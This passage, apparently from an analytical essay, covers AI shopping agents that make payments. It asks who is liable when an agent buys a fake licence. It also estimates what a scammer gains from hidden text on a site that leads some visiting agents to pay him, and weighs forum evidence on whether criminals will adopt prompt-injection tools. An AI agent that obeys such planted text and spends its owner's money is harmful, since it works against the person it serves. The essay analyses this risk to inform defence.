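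The promise doesn't settle what happens if a customer authorises "whatever software you need to fix this" and her agent buys a fake licence. The agent may have made an error, or it may have done as she asked. Musat, writing for The Paypers, notes that it is still unclear how to tell a customer's intention from an agent's mistake. Visa adds that the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer and the seller might all be responsible. Until somebody settles who is responsible, each of them can hope that another will pay, which may delay the controls. Owners of x402 wallets have no card company behind them and will probably bear their own losses.

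### Will attacks on models become routine?

Hardly any AI agents make payments today, but that could change. Mastercard has already enabled its cards for agent payments, shops are adding support, and people who now trust an assistant to choose a television may soon let it buy one. Suppose the typical payment reaches $300 and 10% of the agents visiting a scam site can pay. Even if developers cut the share of agents that obey the site's hidden text to 1%, and banks reverse half the payments, the scammer would on average recover the $150 he spent on the attack after only 1,000 visits. He may not need to spend that $150, since anyone who already runs a scam site can add a hidden paragraph for free. Once one criminal has publicly made money this way, others can copy his text in minutes.

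This is a strong argument about what agents could become. Its weakest assumption is that owners will give agents hundreds of dollars and let them pay strangers without asking. The companies with the most to lose are designing safeguards to prevent this, but Bankr, a smaller company, dropped a safeguard in a rewrite without noticing.

One reason to expect criminals to stay with what works is what they already buy. The injection tools that Proofpoint found on underground forums rent for a fraction of the price of an infostealer, and Google found that the operators of Xanthorox relied on commercial models instead of building their own. In both cases, criminals chose, or charged more for, whatever got results with the least work. Even the card thief in Gambit's investigation, who had capable AI agents, used them for ordinary break-ins.

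Forums are an incomplete guide to what criminals do, because a skilled group with a method that works has good reason not to post about it. The habits seen on forums also date from a time when agents had little money. Criminals who ignored agents when their combined spending was $11,000 a month may take more interest if it reaches $11 million.

For the next year or two, the second forecast seems more likely to be right about mass crime. Shopping agents are still rare, the controls on them are easiest to apply to the large payments that thieves want most, and AI is improving thieves' other options. Criminals have more reason to attack agents that hold a large balance or powerful credentials and also read strangers' text, because one success can repay weeks of work. If the rent for injection tools rose towards that of an infostealer and stayed there, buyers would probably be getting their money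 back, which would be an early sign that the second forecast was wrong.
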